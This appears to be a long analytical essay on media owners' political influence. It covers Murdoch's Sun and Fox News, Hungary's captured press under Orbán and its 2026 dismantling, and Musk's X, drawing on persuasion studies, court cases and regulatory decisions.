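An earlier study of the same election found no effect from the *Sun*, but its first interviews took place after the endorsement, when much of the persuasion may already have happened. *‘It’s The Sun wot won it’* (2016) reports results closer to those of Ladd and Lenz. It links the switch to about 525,000 extra votes for Labour, and the paper's return to the Conservatives in 2010 to about 550,000 extra votes for them. The readers' underlying political views did not change in either case.

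Labour won in 1997 by 3.9 million votes, so Blair would have become prime minister without the *Sun*. He was probably anxious about losing and made concessions for support he didn't need. In 2010 the Conservatives fell 20 seats short of a majority, and half a million votes may have affected how close they came.

### A city that stopped reading the *Sun*

An endorsement lasts for one election campaign, but the *Sun* campaigned against the EU for decades. In *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, Foos and Bischof (2022) looked for the effect of that longer campaign. Between 1996 and 2016, 92% of the newspaper's editorials on European integration were negative.

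In April 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The *Sun* falsely accused Liverpool fans of robbing the dead, and people across Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, stopped buying it. The boycott continues. When researchers telephoned newsagents in 2021, 86% of those in the city said they did not stock the paper. Because the boycott began over football and not Europe, it is a good natural experiment for studying the paper's influence on readers' views of Europe.

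In national surveys, the share of Merseyside people who read the *Sun* fell from 18% to 7%, while readership in the rest of northern England stayed the same. Support for leaving the EU fell 11 points more in Merseyside than in the rest of the north (7 to 17 points, depending on the method). The fall was largest among unskilled workers, who had been the most likely to read the paper. A separate comparison of the 1975 and 2016 referendums put the 2016 Leave vote in Merseyside 8 to 9 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

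These effects look too large. Readership and support for leaving both fell by 11 points. If only former readers had changed their minds, the persuasion rate would be over 100%, which is impossible. UnHerd (2019) made a similar complaint about an early draft, noting that the 43,000 lost sales equalled only 3% of Merseyside's population. That comparison is a little unfair because several people read each copy, but the effects still look too large in the survey figures, which count readers.

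The effect could have spread beyond the *Sun*'s own readers in a few ways. Many people switched to the *Daily Mirror*, which was friendlier to the EU, and former readers no longer passed the *Sun*'s stories on to friends. Some people may also have come to distrust any cause the *Sun* supported. That distrust would be a real effect, but it would reflect the city's anger at the newspaper and give little evidence of how many minds the *Sun* changed elsewhere.

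UnHerd suggests another explanation. Merseyside was a Labour stronghold, and its voters may have warmed to Europe as Labour did and as the Conservatives, whom they hated, turned against it. Foos and Bischof reply that Labour had dropped its policy of leaving before the boycott began, and they get similar results when they compare people who support the same party. UnHerd also points out that Manchester, which had no boycott, voted slightly more strongly for Remain than Liverpool did. This objection is weaker because the study compares how much each area changed, and Merseyside started out more hostile to Europe than the rest of the north.

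The direction of the result is fairly convincing, but its size is much less so, because the survey had only 908 respondents in Merseyside over two decades and other things happened to the region in that time.

### Fox News and its viewers

Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. For *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2006) collected voting data for 9,256 American towns, a fifth of which got the channel on cable within four years of its launch. In the published version (2007), they found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points where Fox News was available. The channel also raised turnout and helped Republican candidates for the Senate, so its influence extended beyond opinions of George W. Bush.

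An effect this small can still decide a close election. Floridians cast about six million votes in 2000, and Bush won the state by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. If a fifth of the state's votes came from towns with Fox News, a gain of 0.4 points in those towns would have given him nearly 5,000 votes.

Fox News persuaded an estimated 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is counted. Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's position in the cable line-up to measure its influence. They confirmed the rough size of the effect in 2000 and found that it grew up to 2008, as the audience increased and the slant became more conservative. A typical difference in position led people to watch Fox News for two and a half more minutes a week. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said this raised the probability of voting Republican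 by 0.3 percentage points. He warned that channel position is only a tool for measuring the influence of Fox News, and that the channel's full effect is much larger.

Neither study could show what viewers had come to believe. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with a randomised trial. In September 2020 they paid some regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week, and compared them with other Fox viewers whom they left alone. After a month, the viewers paid to watch CNN were more likely to think that other countries had handled Covid better and more willing to support voting by post. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to expect activists to shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won.

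After the payments ended, most of the viewers went back to Fox News, and the changes had largely faded within about two months. Partisan television may need repetition to keep its effect, and people who watch it every night get that repetition. Broockman and Kalla also think much of a channel's influence comes from what it leaves out. CNN covered the pandemic heavily that month, while Fox News gave more time to violence at protests.

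| Evidence | Effect | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that switched to Labour, 1997 (Ladd and Lenz) | +8.6 to +10.4 points for Labour among readers | 17–20% |
| *Sun* boycott, from 1989 (Foos and Bischof) | −11 points for leaving the EU across Merseyside | no usable rate |
| Arrival of Fox News, by 2000 (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | +0.4 to +0.7 points for Republicans in towns with the channel | 3–28% |
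| Cable position of Fox News (Martin and Yurukoglu) | +0.3 points for 2.5 extra minutes a week | no comparable rate |
| Fox viewers paid to watch CNN, 2020 (Broockman and Kalla) | changed beliefs, mostly gone in two months | did not measure votes this way |

The two usable rates suggest that Murdoch's outlets persuade roughly as well as other partisan media do. He has had more influence than most owners mainly because he has had more readers and viewers.

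### Do the outlets lead or follow?

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the slant of American daily newspapers depends much more on their readers' politics than on who owns them. If this were true of Murdoch's outlets, they would mostly reflect opinions their audiences already held, and owning them would give him little political power.

The 1997 evidence goes against this view, and so does a finding by Martin and Yurukoglu. They calculated that Fox News would have attracted the most viewers with a slant much closer to the centre than the one it had. The channel seems to have given up some potential viewers to stay as conservative as it was.

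After the 2020 presidential election, Fox News clearly followed its audience. On election night it was the first network to project that Biden had won Arizona. The projection was correct, but many viewers were furious, and some left for Newsmax, a smaller channel further to the right. Over the next few weeks, Fox hosts and guests repeatedly claimed that Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, had rigged the count.

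Dominion sued Fox for defamation, and in early 2023 its court filings made internal Fox messages public. The host Tucker Carlson wanted a reporter fired for fact-checking one of Donald Trump's posts about Dominion, and complained that the share price was down. The chief executive, Suzanne Scott, called a separate on-air fact-check "bad for business". Murdoch had privately called the claims of Trump's lawyers "really crazy stuff". Under oath, he accepted that some of his hosts had endorsed the false story and that he could have kept the lawyers off the air but hadn't.

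Dominion's lawyers chose which messages to quote, and Fox accused them of cherry-picking. But Murdoch's testimony is hard to dismiss. The owner of America's most-watched news channel thought the story was nonsense and let it run. The messages suggest that fear of losing viewers was a large part of the reason.

An owner can probably influence an audience on matters it has no firm opinion about. Foos and Bischof expect long, one-sided coverage to have large effects on a new issue and small effects once people have made up their minds. European integration was a remote subject for most *Sun* readers in 1989. In November 2020, Fox viewers cared most about whether Trump had won, and they could switch to other outlets. Fox News's slant over the previous 24 years had also helped attract viewers who expected it to take their side, and it was now afraid of losing them.

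Murdoch ran into the same limit two years later. After the 2022 midterm elections, his *New York Post* hailed Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, as "DeFuture" of the Republican Party, but Republican voters nominated Trump again by a wide margin, and Fox News followed them. Like Beaverbrook, Murdoch could not pick the leader of the party his audience supported.

### The checks on Murdoch

In June 2010 Murdoch's company, News Corporation, offered to buy the 61% of the satellite broadcaster BSkyB that it did not already own. Under a public interest test in British law, a minister can intervene in a media merger that may harm plurality. The minister can take advice from Ofcom and order a full investigation by the competition authority before deciding whether the merger can go ahead.

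Ofcom advised a full investigation of Murdoch's bid for full ownership of the broadcaster BSkyB. Vince Cable, the minister in charge, lost responsibility for the case after he told undercover reporters that he had "declared war" on Murdoch. His replacement, Jeremy Hunt, was ready to let the bid through without one if Murdoch's company spun off Sky News. Then, in July 2011, the *Guardian* reported that journalists at Murdoch's *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Murdoch closed the paper within days. He withdrew the bid on 13 July, hours before the House of Commons was due to approve a motion, backed by all the main parties, calling on him to do so.

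A rival newspaper therefore stopped Murdoch's bid for BSkyB, which the legal test had been about to allow. The *Guardian* had been reporting on the hacking for two years, while the police and most of the press showed little interest. Politicians had been afraid to oppose Murdoch alone, and the Dowler story let them all do it on the same day, much as the televised tape let protesters in Peru act together. But the effect wore off. Murdoch launched a Sunday edition of the *Sun* seven months later, and in 2018 the government cancelled the second part of the public inquiry into the press.

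The public interest test worked better the second time. In December 2016, 21st Century Fox, the film and television company that Murdoch had separated from his newspapers, bid for the same 61% of the broadcaster, now called Sky. This time the government ordered a full investigation, and in 2018 the Competition and Markets Authority found that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. It counted the family's newspapers and Sky News together, although they belonged to separate companies, and noted that nearly a third of the population used the family's news outlets.

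The government said the deal could go ahead only if Fox sold Sky News. The American company Comcast then outbid Fox for Sky, and Fox sold Comcast its existing 39% stake. Murdoch lost his place in British television because Comcast offered more, but the investigation had delayed his bid long enough for Comcast to make an offer.

This is the best legal result in the Murdoch story, because the authorities acted before the harm and did not have to prove that anybody had broken a law. But the test applies only to proposed purchases, so it could not affect the papers Murdoch already owned. It also leaves the decision to a minister, who may want the *Sun*'s support at the next election.

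Dominion's lawsuit came after the harm. In April 2023, just before the trial was due to open, Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million, a serious penalty given that its parent company had earned a net profit of about $1.2 billion the year before. The judge had already ruled that the claims about Dominion were false, and Fox acknowledged the ruling but did not have to apologise on air. Carlson left the channel a few days after the settlement. Newsmax, which had aired similar claims, paid Dominion $67 million in 2025.

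The settlement gave every broadcaster a good reason not to accuse a named company of rigging an election, but much less reason to avoid saying that someone had rigged it. Defamation law protects people and businesses with a reputation to lose and enough money to sue, and the voters whom the story misled had no claim of their own. The case was probably more useful for what it revealed than as a deterrent, because Murdoch had to explain under oath why he let the story run, and no regulator had the power to make him do that.

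Murdoch's family was one possible check on his influence. A trust set up in 1999 gave his four eldest children equal votes over the companies after his death, and at least one of them, James, had publicly criticised the outlets' politics. In 2023 Murdoch tried to change the trust to give sole control to his son Lachlan, who shares his views. He argued that keeping the outlets conservative would protect their value for all the children. A Nevada court official rejected the change in December 2024, finding that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in bad faith.

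The victory gave James, Elisabeth and Prudence something valuable to sell, and in September 2025 they agreed to give up their interests for about $1.1 billion each. Lachlan now controls Fox and News Corp through a new trust that runs until 2050.

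## Hungary's pro-government media, 2010–2026

Media owners in Hungary depended on the prime minister, whereas British prime ministers courted Rupert Murdoch because he owned newspapers they could not control. Friends and allies of Viktor Orbán, who governed from 2010 to 2026, bought up much of the country's media, and the state supplied a good part of their income. *Media Capture in Europe* (2023), published by MDIF, a fund that invests in independent news companies, calls Hungary a textbook case of media capture. But in April 2026, with this system still fully in place, Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost an election by almost 20 points.

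### A loyal regulator and a college roommate

Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution, and soon passed a new media law. After an outcry at home and in the EU, the government softened some of the most alarming clauses, such as those allowing very large fines for newsrooms. *The Art of Media War* (2022), a history by the independent Hungarian news site 444, argues that these clauses were only ever meant to draw criticism. The government kept the parts that mattered in the long run, which gave it a say over radio frequencies and media mergers. *How Victor Orbán is Using Advertising, Regulation and Buyouts* (Cross-Kovoor, 2021) describes how Fidesz also filled the Media Council, which regulates broadcasting, with its own supporters and turned the state broadcaster into a mouthpiece.

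The regulator's decisions helped Lajos Simicska, who had been Orbán's college roommate and had run the tax authority during Orbán's first government (1998–2002). Simicska's group owned *Magyar Nemzet*, the main right-wing daily, and bought several billboard companies in 2009. In 2011 a close business partner of his added *Metropol*, a free tabloid handed out in subway stations.

In February 2015 Orbán and Simicska fell out. Several senior journalists resigned from *Magyar Nemzet* on the same day, and Simicska insulted Orbán obscenely in interviews. Orbán had let Simicska, now his enemy, own nearly all of the pro-government private media.

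New owners soon replaced Simicska. *Magyar Nemzet*'s former editor started another pro-government daily. A group connected to the cousin of the central bank's governor bought Origo, one of the two biggest news sites, and a government commissioner bought TV2, one of the two main commercial channels. The mayor of the village where Orbán has his weekend home bought a string of local newspapers. These owners had no close business ties to each other, so none could do as much damage as Simicska by changing sides. By 2016, outlets connected to the right were getting 42% of private firms' television advertising and about a quarter of their newspaper and online advertising.

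### What the state's advertising bought

A government that advertises in friendly newspapers can always say that it wants to reach their readers. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, tested this by comparing state-owned companies, such as the national lottery and the utilities, with private ones. Private companies advertise where their customers are, so their choices are a rough guide to what an ordinary advertiser would do. The working draft, Szeidl and Szucs (2017), has these figures:

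| Event | Share of state-owned firms' advertising | Private firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidesz returns to power, 2010 | *Magyar Nemzet*, compared with the main left-wing daily: 43% to 91% | followed circulation |
| Simicska's partner buys *Metropol*, 2011 | *Metropol*: 20% to 50% | stayed low |
| Fidesz returns to power, 2010 | Simicska's billboards: 30% to over 80% | stayed under 30% |
| Orbán and Simicska fall out, 2015 | Simicska's two dailies: 60% to 20% | no change |

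It is hard to think of a commercial reason for any of these shifts, and the money stopped almost as soon as the friendship ended. State companies may have wanted to reach different people under a right-wing government, but that would not explain the shift at *Metropol*, whose readers did not change in the month it was sold. Nor would a wish among ministers to support conservative journalism explain the spending on billboards, which carry none.

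In return, the owners' outlets gave corruption less coverage. Szeidl and Szucs counted articles about scandals that involved alleged abuse of public money. Before the quarrel, *Magyar Nemzet* gave corruption slightly less space than *Magyar Hírlap*, a smaller right-wing daily that Simicska did not own. Afterwards it gave corruption about 70% more, which nearly closed the gap with the main left-wing daily. Origo had covered corruption about as much as its rival Index, but its coverage fell a little after its publisher replaced the editor in 2014, and much further after the sale in 2016. State companies' advertising on the site rose in the same two steps.

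Billboards were also useful at elections. In the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, Fidesz placed a far larger share of its billboard advertising with Simicska's companies than private firms did, and the other parties placed a far smaller one. Before he bought those companies, these shares had differed little. Szeidl and Szucs think he subsidised Fidesz's posters and rationed the other parties'.

None of these events quite proves that the money changed the coverage. Simicska had personal reasons to print stories about corruption once he hated the prime minister. Origo's new owners may have sincerely liked the government. The published paper uses a formal model to separate an owner's own politics from the exchange of favours, and finds that both mattered. It also finds that the two are connected, because state advertising makes a media company more profitable for pro-government investors, who are then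 more likely to buy one.

The draft also estimates the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model of how governments buy the media's silence. Giving a connected outlet a dollar's worth of advertising cost the government about $1.90. In the model, a cost this high should make capture harder to afford, but Orbán was spending the budgets of the lottery and the electricity company. The public bore the extra cost, so it probably did little to restrain him.

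### One foundation, 476 outlets

On 28 November 2018, businessmen friendly to Fidesz gave 476 media outlets to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). They received no payment, according to Medvegy's *Orbán's Media Empire Unlawfully Given Green Light*. The foundation's outlets now included every regional newspaper in the country, the only national commercial radio station, a news channel and Origo. CEETV, a trade publication, put the foundation's share of news-market turnover at 40%.

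Owners do not normally give away hundreds of businesses in an afternoon, so the gift makes more sense if they had been holding the outlets for someone else. A foundation also solved the problem Simicska had caused, because it has no owner who can fall out with the prime minister and take the newspapers with him. In Besley and Prat's terms, a single decision about whether to publish had replaced many separate ones.

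The competition authority normally had to approve a merger of this size, and the media authority assessed its effect on plurality. But Fidesz had amended the law in 2013 to let the government exempt any merger "of strategic importance at a national level" if this served the public interest. Orbán signed a decree exempting KESMA on 5 December 2018. The Government Communication Centre (2018) said it was the twenty-first such decision and was meant to save the printed press, above all the county newspapers.

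The foundation had already notified the competition authority of the deal when the decree came out. GVH (2020), a statement by the authority, reports that the Budapest High Court thought the earlier notification made no difference. The court told the authority to redo its paperwork but confirmed that the authority had no power to examine the merger.

A quarter of members of parliament challenged the decree in the Constitutional Court, which upheld it in June 2020. The judges held that only the government could decide what was in the public interest, and that a court had neither the power nor the tools to check. Index's *Hungarian Constitutional Court approves exempting pro-government media from antitrust regulation* (2020) describes this reasoning as circular, because the public interest served by creating the conglomerate was its creation. On plurality, the court suggested that an owner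 might want its outlets to serve the widest possible audience. By then, pro-government outlets, mostly KESMA's, were receiving as much as 76% of state advertising in some months.

Under Britain's public interest test, a minister also makes the final decision, but must first let regulators investigate and publish their findings, or explain why not. In Hungary, a politician made the decision and prevented an investigation with one signature.

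The capture was never complete. The commercial channel RTL and several news sites stayed outside it. A month after that report on the Constitutional Court, Index's management dismissed its editor, and most of the journalists resigned. They started a new site, Telex, with donations from readers. A government that buys a newsroom may lose its journalists, who can reach the whole country again online within months.

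### Four landslides and a defeat

Orbán's Hungary is the standard European example of an informational autocracy. Such a regime still holds elections that it could lose, so it has to convince citizens that the leader is competent and popular, and above all that nobody else could govern. Many Hungarians who disliked Fidesz came to think its next victory was inevitable. This belief helped Fidesz win elections, because they saw little point in working for an opposition that seemed bound to lose.

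| Election | Fidesz's list vote | Fidesz's seats | Fidesz's position in the media |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 53% | 68% | in opposition, with Simicska's support |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% | loyal regulator and state broadcaster, Simicska's outlets |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% | several friendly owners |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% | KESMA |
| 2026 | 36% (votes cast in Hungary) | 26% | KESMA |

These results are weak evidence that media control wins elections. Fidesz won its first landslide while in opposition, before it controlled the regulator or the state broadcaster, and its vote share fell after four years of controlling both. Much of its later success came from a divided opposition and an electoral system that gives the largest party many extra seats.

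Media control could still have mattered a great deal, even if its persuasive effect was small. In 2014 and in 2018 Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats, exactly the number needed to change the constitution. With one seat fewer, it would have needed another party's help.

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 55.8% of the domestic list vote and 141 seats. Fidesz won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the radical-right Mi Hazánk took the remaining six. Tisza had been a serious party for only two years. The electoral system that had favoured Fidesz now gave Tisza the largest majority since the end of communism.

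The most detailed account of the campaign so far is a study by Political Capital, a Budapest think tank, for the EU-funded Hungarian Digital Media Observatory. The study covers only communication, so its explanations for the defeat tend to emphasize communication.

For years Fidesz had paid to put its messages in people's social media feeds. In the first nine months of 2025, party politicians, government agencies and allied organisations spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Meta's and Google's platforms. This was 87% of all such spending in Hungary; everyone else spent about €1.4 million. Both companies then stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, shortly before a new EU regulation on them took effect.

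Groups allied with Fidesz kept some of the advertising going by setting up new Facebook pages and relaunching advertisements within moments of their removal. In some cases they imitated the look of other opposition parties to attack Tisza's candidates. Political Capital still concludes that most paid political advertising disappeared and that Fidesz lost much of its advantage. Two American companies did more than any Hungarian regulator to even out the campaign, but they acted for their own reasons and could presumably reverse the decision just as easily.

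Without advertising, parties needed people to choose to watch and share their posts. Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms but got less response. In the last week, its politicians posted about two and a half times as often as Tisza's but received roughly 3.5 million fewer reactions. Magyar's 61 Facebook posts got about 50% more interactions than Orbán's 81, or about twice as many per post.

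Reactions don't measure votes, and a candidate who is already winning will probably get more reactions. But the figures do show that a party can control a huge amount of output without controlling what people pay attention to.

### AI-made videos of a war

Fidesz's main message was that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Fidesz and its allies used AI-generated video to illustrate this message far more than any other party did. The video that caused the most outrage showed a young girl waiting for her father to come home from the front, then showed him being captured and executed. The party's central Facebook page and its Budapest branch both posted it, drawing 842,000 and 714,000 views in a country of fewer than ten million people.

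In a survey a few weeks before the election, Political Capital found that 73% of social media users had come across manipulative AI-made political content. It had misled more than a third of them, and another 52% were uncertain whether it was real. 90% of respondents said this use of AI in politics was entirely unacceptable.

Political Capital infers that the videos probably failed, because people had already heard the war message so often that repeating it only reinforced what they believed. The survey can't establish this. People often dislike a kind of advertising that works on them, and the 90% presumably includes many whom the videos fooled. Exposure is also hard to measure in a survey, since people can't report a fake that they still believe is genuine. Tisza's supporters reported the most exposure, at 88%, but that may be because they were quicker to suspect that a Fidesz video was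 fake.

Public opinion about the war is better evidence. Surveys by another institute, Policy Solutions, found that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, just as Fidesz was trying hardest to raise it. Political Capital found that 62% of the public rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, although 78% of government supporters accepted it. After an explosive device turned up near a gas pipeline in Serbia a week before the vote, most undecided voters told the pollster Medián that they thought it had been staged.

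Even these figures have no comparison group. Fear of war might have fallen further without the videos, as people got used to a conflict in its fifth year. A randomised experiment, like those researchers have run on AI persuasion, could have tested this. The videos may also have helped Fidesz by keeping its remaining voters loyal enough to turn out, an effect that a survey of the whole public would miss.

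### Why the media did not save Fidesz

The simplest explanation for Orbán's defeat is that voters were worse off. Hungary had the highest inflation in the EU in 2023, and Tisza campaigned on living standards, corruption, hospitals and schools. People can check such things without a newspaper, but a voter in a small town has no independent way to find out what Ukraine intends, which may be why Fidesz focused mainly on foreign policy. Still, Hungarians had been unhappy with their public services for years without voting Orbán out, so discontent alone probably wasn't enough.

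Magyar gave unhappy voters an alternative. He came from Fidesz's own circles, so he was harder to portray as a product of the old left. His party, Tisza, won 30% in the European election of June 2024, three months after it formed. A year later the pollster Medián found that 53% of people considered him a competent potential prime minister, against 44% for Orbán, and that slightly more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. This must have hurt the government, because its strength depended on seeming irreplaceable.

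The June 2025 poll came before Meta and Google stopped political advertising and before the last and most extreme stage of the AI campaign, so neither can explain why Fidesz no longer seemed certain to win. Both may have affected the size of its defeat.

Magyar got around the captured outlets partly by speaking to voters directly. He toured the country, streamed live on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and answered people in the comments. Orbán's short videos were supposed to look spontaneous but mostly repeated the party's slogans. In Peru, Montesinos could hide an opposition press conference from the public by keeping it off five channels. Orbán had no such control over Facebook, where Magyar could reach hundreds of thousands of people from a phone.

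Surviving independent outlets, including the investigative sites Direkt36 and VSquare, published leaks that Magyar could not have produced himself. The leaks concerned the foreign minister's conversations with his Russian counterpart, including an alleged promise to help get somebody removed from the EU's sanctions list. Fidesz had always presented itself as the defender of Hungarian sovereignty, and Tisza could now challenge that claim. Nearly half of the people in Political Capital's survey thought Russia was likely to interfere in the election, far more than expected this of Ukraine or the EU. That is consistent with the reporting having reached voters, but without an earlier survey asking the same question, it is impossible to say how many minds it changed.

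Political Capital also gives warnings much of the credit. Magyar used leaks from inside Fidesz to tell voters which smears were coming, and the study suggests that parts of the pro-government media held back an alleged sex video involving two Tisza politicians because he had already spoiled its effect. Psychologists have good evidence that advance warnings make people harder to manipulate. But nobody has measured how well the warnings worked in Hungary, and Political Capital is not a neutral judge, because it was one of the organisations that warned about Russian influence.

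The last explanation is that Fidesz believed its own propaganda. Pollsters aligned with the government kept reporting comfortable leads, and one Fidesz politician admitted after the election, "We deceived ourselves." This is a weakness of captured media, because a leader who pays for flattering news tends to get flattering information too, and loses one of the main ways to find out that a strategy is failing. But losing politicians have good reason to blame the polls, and accurate polls would not have lowered inflation or got rid of Magyar. Self-deception is a better explanation for Fidesz's failure to change course than for its loss of voters.

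Hardship and a credible challenger seem to have mattered most, with the leaks and the end of paid advertising making the campaign less one-sided. Nobody can measure how much each factor contributed with the evidence available, because every Hungarian voter experienced all of them at once.

### Was it an autocracy if it could lose?

Orbán's defenders can point out that he lost by a wide margin and left office. They may question whether the media were as captured as his critics said, since a two-year-old party won a two-thirds majority.

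The defeat refutes the strongest version of the criticism, that Hungarians could no longer remove their government by voting, but it doesn't show that the earlier elections were fair. An undemocratic ruler can also lose a vote. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator, lost a referendum on extending his rule in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990.

Control of the media gives a government an unfair but limited advantage. Suppose it was worth ten points in the gap between the two main parties. That would have been plenty to protect a two-thirds majority that rested on a single seat, but far too little to reverse a defeat of almost 20 points. With fair coverage, the opposition would have won by almost 30. On this view, a captured media system makes a government harder to vote out, and Hungarians did so in 2026, after 16 years, when things had gone badly enough.

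### Taking the system apart

*Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda* (2026), from Pester Lloyd, a German-language news site about Hungary, describes the media bill that Magyar's government presented in June. The bill abolished MTVA, the organisation behind the state broadcaster, made the news agency MTI independent and created new supervisory bodies. Parliament passed it on 23 June. According to HVG's *Szombaton megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása* (2026), the law appeared in the official gazette on 26 June, and the heads of public media lost their posts the next day.

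The government also changed how state bodies buy advertising and other communication, which they previously had to do through one central office. HVG's *A kormány kinyírta a központosított állami kommunikációt* (2026) reports that they may now buy it themselves and can no longer use the office's existing framework contracts. This makes it harder for one person to direct the whole budget to friendly outlets, though a ministry could still direct its own budget to them.

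KESMA's newspaper business began to shrink almost immediately. Its publisher, Mediaworks, closed the tabloids *Bors* and *Ripost*, and on 1 August it turned *Magyar Nemzet* and twelve county dailies into weeklies, leaving only three county papers as dailies. In late July the company was planning to cut about 200 more jobs, according to Népszava's *Folytatódik a Mediaworks leépítése, újabb 200 embert küldhetnek el* (2026). This fits Besley and Prat's point that some outlets in a captured industry exist only to collect the government's money.

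Some readers have been left without a local daily, because KESMA's papers were often the only ones and nothing has yet replaced them. The Orbán government had justified KESMA as a way to save the county press, but its papers took up space that independent local papers might have filled. In *Polyák Gábor* (Németh, 2026), the new head of the Media Council says that Hungary is the first country in the world where the political daily has ceased to exist.

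The media authority's new head, Gábor Polyák, is a media scholar who had long criticised the old system. In November he announced a review of the whole media market (Haász, 2026, *A teljes magyar médiapiacot átvizsgálja a médiahatóság*). The authority will assess KESMA's outlets together instead of one at a time, along with KESMA's unusually large printing capacity. It will also look at the role of AI and at a large purchase made in 2025 by Indamedia, which now owns Index. The old council had not examined that purchase, although the European Media Freedom Act required it to. KESMA still exists, eight years after the merger that no regulator was allowed to review.

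Reservations about the new arrangements mostly concern who will control them. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, praised much of the draft law, including balanced boards and open competition for the top jobs, but warned that a few political appointees could still override the safeguards. The search for a director-general of the new public broadcaster has at least been unusually open. Candidates presented themselves on a livestream, according to Pester Lloyd's *Bewerbung des Chefs im Livestream* (2026), although one new body makes the decision.

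Polyák's council has also become stricter. In November it ordered TV2 to publish a statement about its one-sided coverage of a Tisza petition, and ruled against the public broadcaster because newsreaders had added their own opinions to political news twelve times in three days. Portfolio's *Ennek vége* (2026) reports that the council will now judge balance by the impression an average viewer gets, and that it considers some YouTube programmes to be within its jurisdiction. The council also raised concerns about public-media interviews with Magyar, but found no violation. These rulings may all be fair, but a standard this broad leaves a lot to the judgement of the council's members, and Fidesz showed in 2010 how quickly a new majority can replace them.

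On 3 December the government submitted a bill that would remove the competition authority's president and the deputy who heads its decision-making council on 1 January 2027. In *A rendszerváltásnak a Gazdasági Versenyhivatalig is el kell érnie* (2026), Cseres, a professor of competition law at the University of Amsterdam, agrees that the authority let political considerations override competition policy under Orbán. But she thinks that dismissing the head of the council raises problems under EU law, and that new leaders will not make the authority independent unless the government also gives up its influence over them.

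## Technology owners: X, Grok and the Paramount–Warner merger

Meta and Google weakened Fidesz's campaign in Hungary by changing their advertising policies. Owners of technology companies also have editorial control that Hearst lacked. A newspaper owner who wants slanted articles needs journalists to write them. The owner of a social network can let users write what they like and change only the order in which others see their posts. The owner of a chatbot can alter its answers on a subject by adding a sentence to its instructions.

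### Musk buys Twitter

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He said he wanted to protect free speech, and the previous managers had given him some reason for concern. Shortly before the 2020 election, they blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son, a decision Twitter's chief executive later called a mistake. They also banned Donald Trump while he was still president.

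Musk cut most of the staff, let Trump and thousands of other banned users return, and stopped enforcing the rules on Covid misinformation. He also sold the blue check marks that Twitter had given to well-known people, and ranked paying users' replies higher. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got more views than Musk's. Press owners have always been able to put their opinions on the front page, and readers could guess who had put them there, but people scrolling through X see Musk's posts keep appearing without seeing why.

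Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, soon after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. He interviewed Trump on X, spent more than $250 million on the campaign and posted constantly about the election to about 200 million followers. In September X blocked links to a leaked Trump campaign file on his running mate, JD Vance, because it contained private information. Musk had condemned Twitter's previous managers for a very similar decision.

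Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from about the day of the endorsement, rising more than views of other political accounts' posts. A change in how X ranks posts may have contributed, but Musk would probably have attracted more attention that week anyway. Nobody has a good estimate of how many votes X moved in 2024. Under its earlier owners, Twitter seems to have hurt Trump. Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared counties with more and fewer Twitter users and concluded that the platform lowered his vote share in 2016 and 2020.

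After the election, Trump made Musk the leading figure in the Department of Government Efficiency, a project to cut federal spending and staff. Musk's companies held large federal contracts at the time. Musk left at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking Trump's tax and spending bill on X. He claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel the contracts. In a YouGov poll, 71% of Republicans sided with Trump and 6% with Musk. Congress passed the bill a month later. Musk announced a new party but did little with it, and he had reconciled with Trump by the autumn.

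American courts made Musk much safer than Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky had been in Russia, and he kept X. But he could not turn conservatives against Trump, and neither could Rupert Murdoch's outlets.

### Switching the feed algorithm on and off

Until 2016 Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It then added an algorithm that scores posts for each user, moves some up and inserts others from accounts the user doesn't follow. X let people choose between the chronological and algorithmic feeds, so researchers could test the algorithm without the company's help.

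In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe a randomised experiment on active American users in the summer of 2023. They paid people to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study tests both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

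| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects, since 3,759 people took part in the switching-off experiment, compared with 1,206 in the switching-on experiment.

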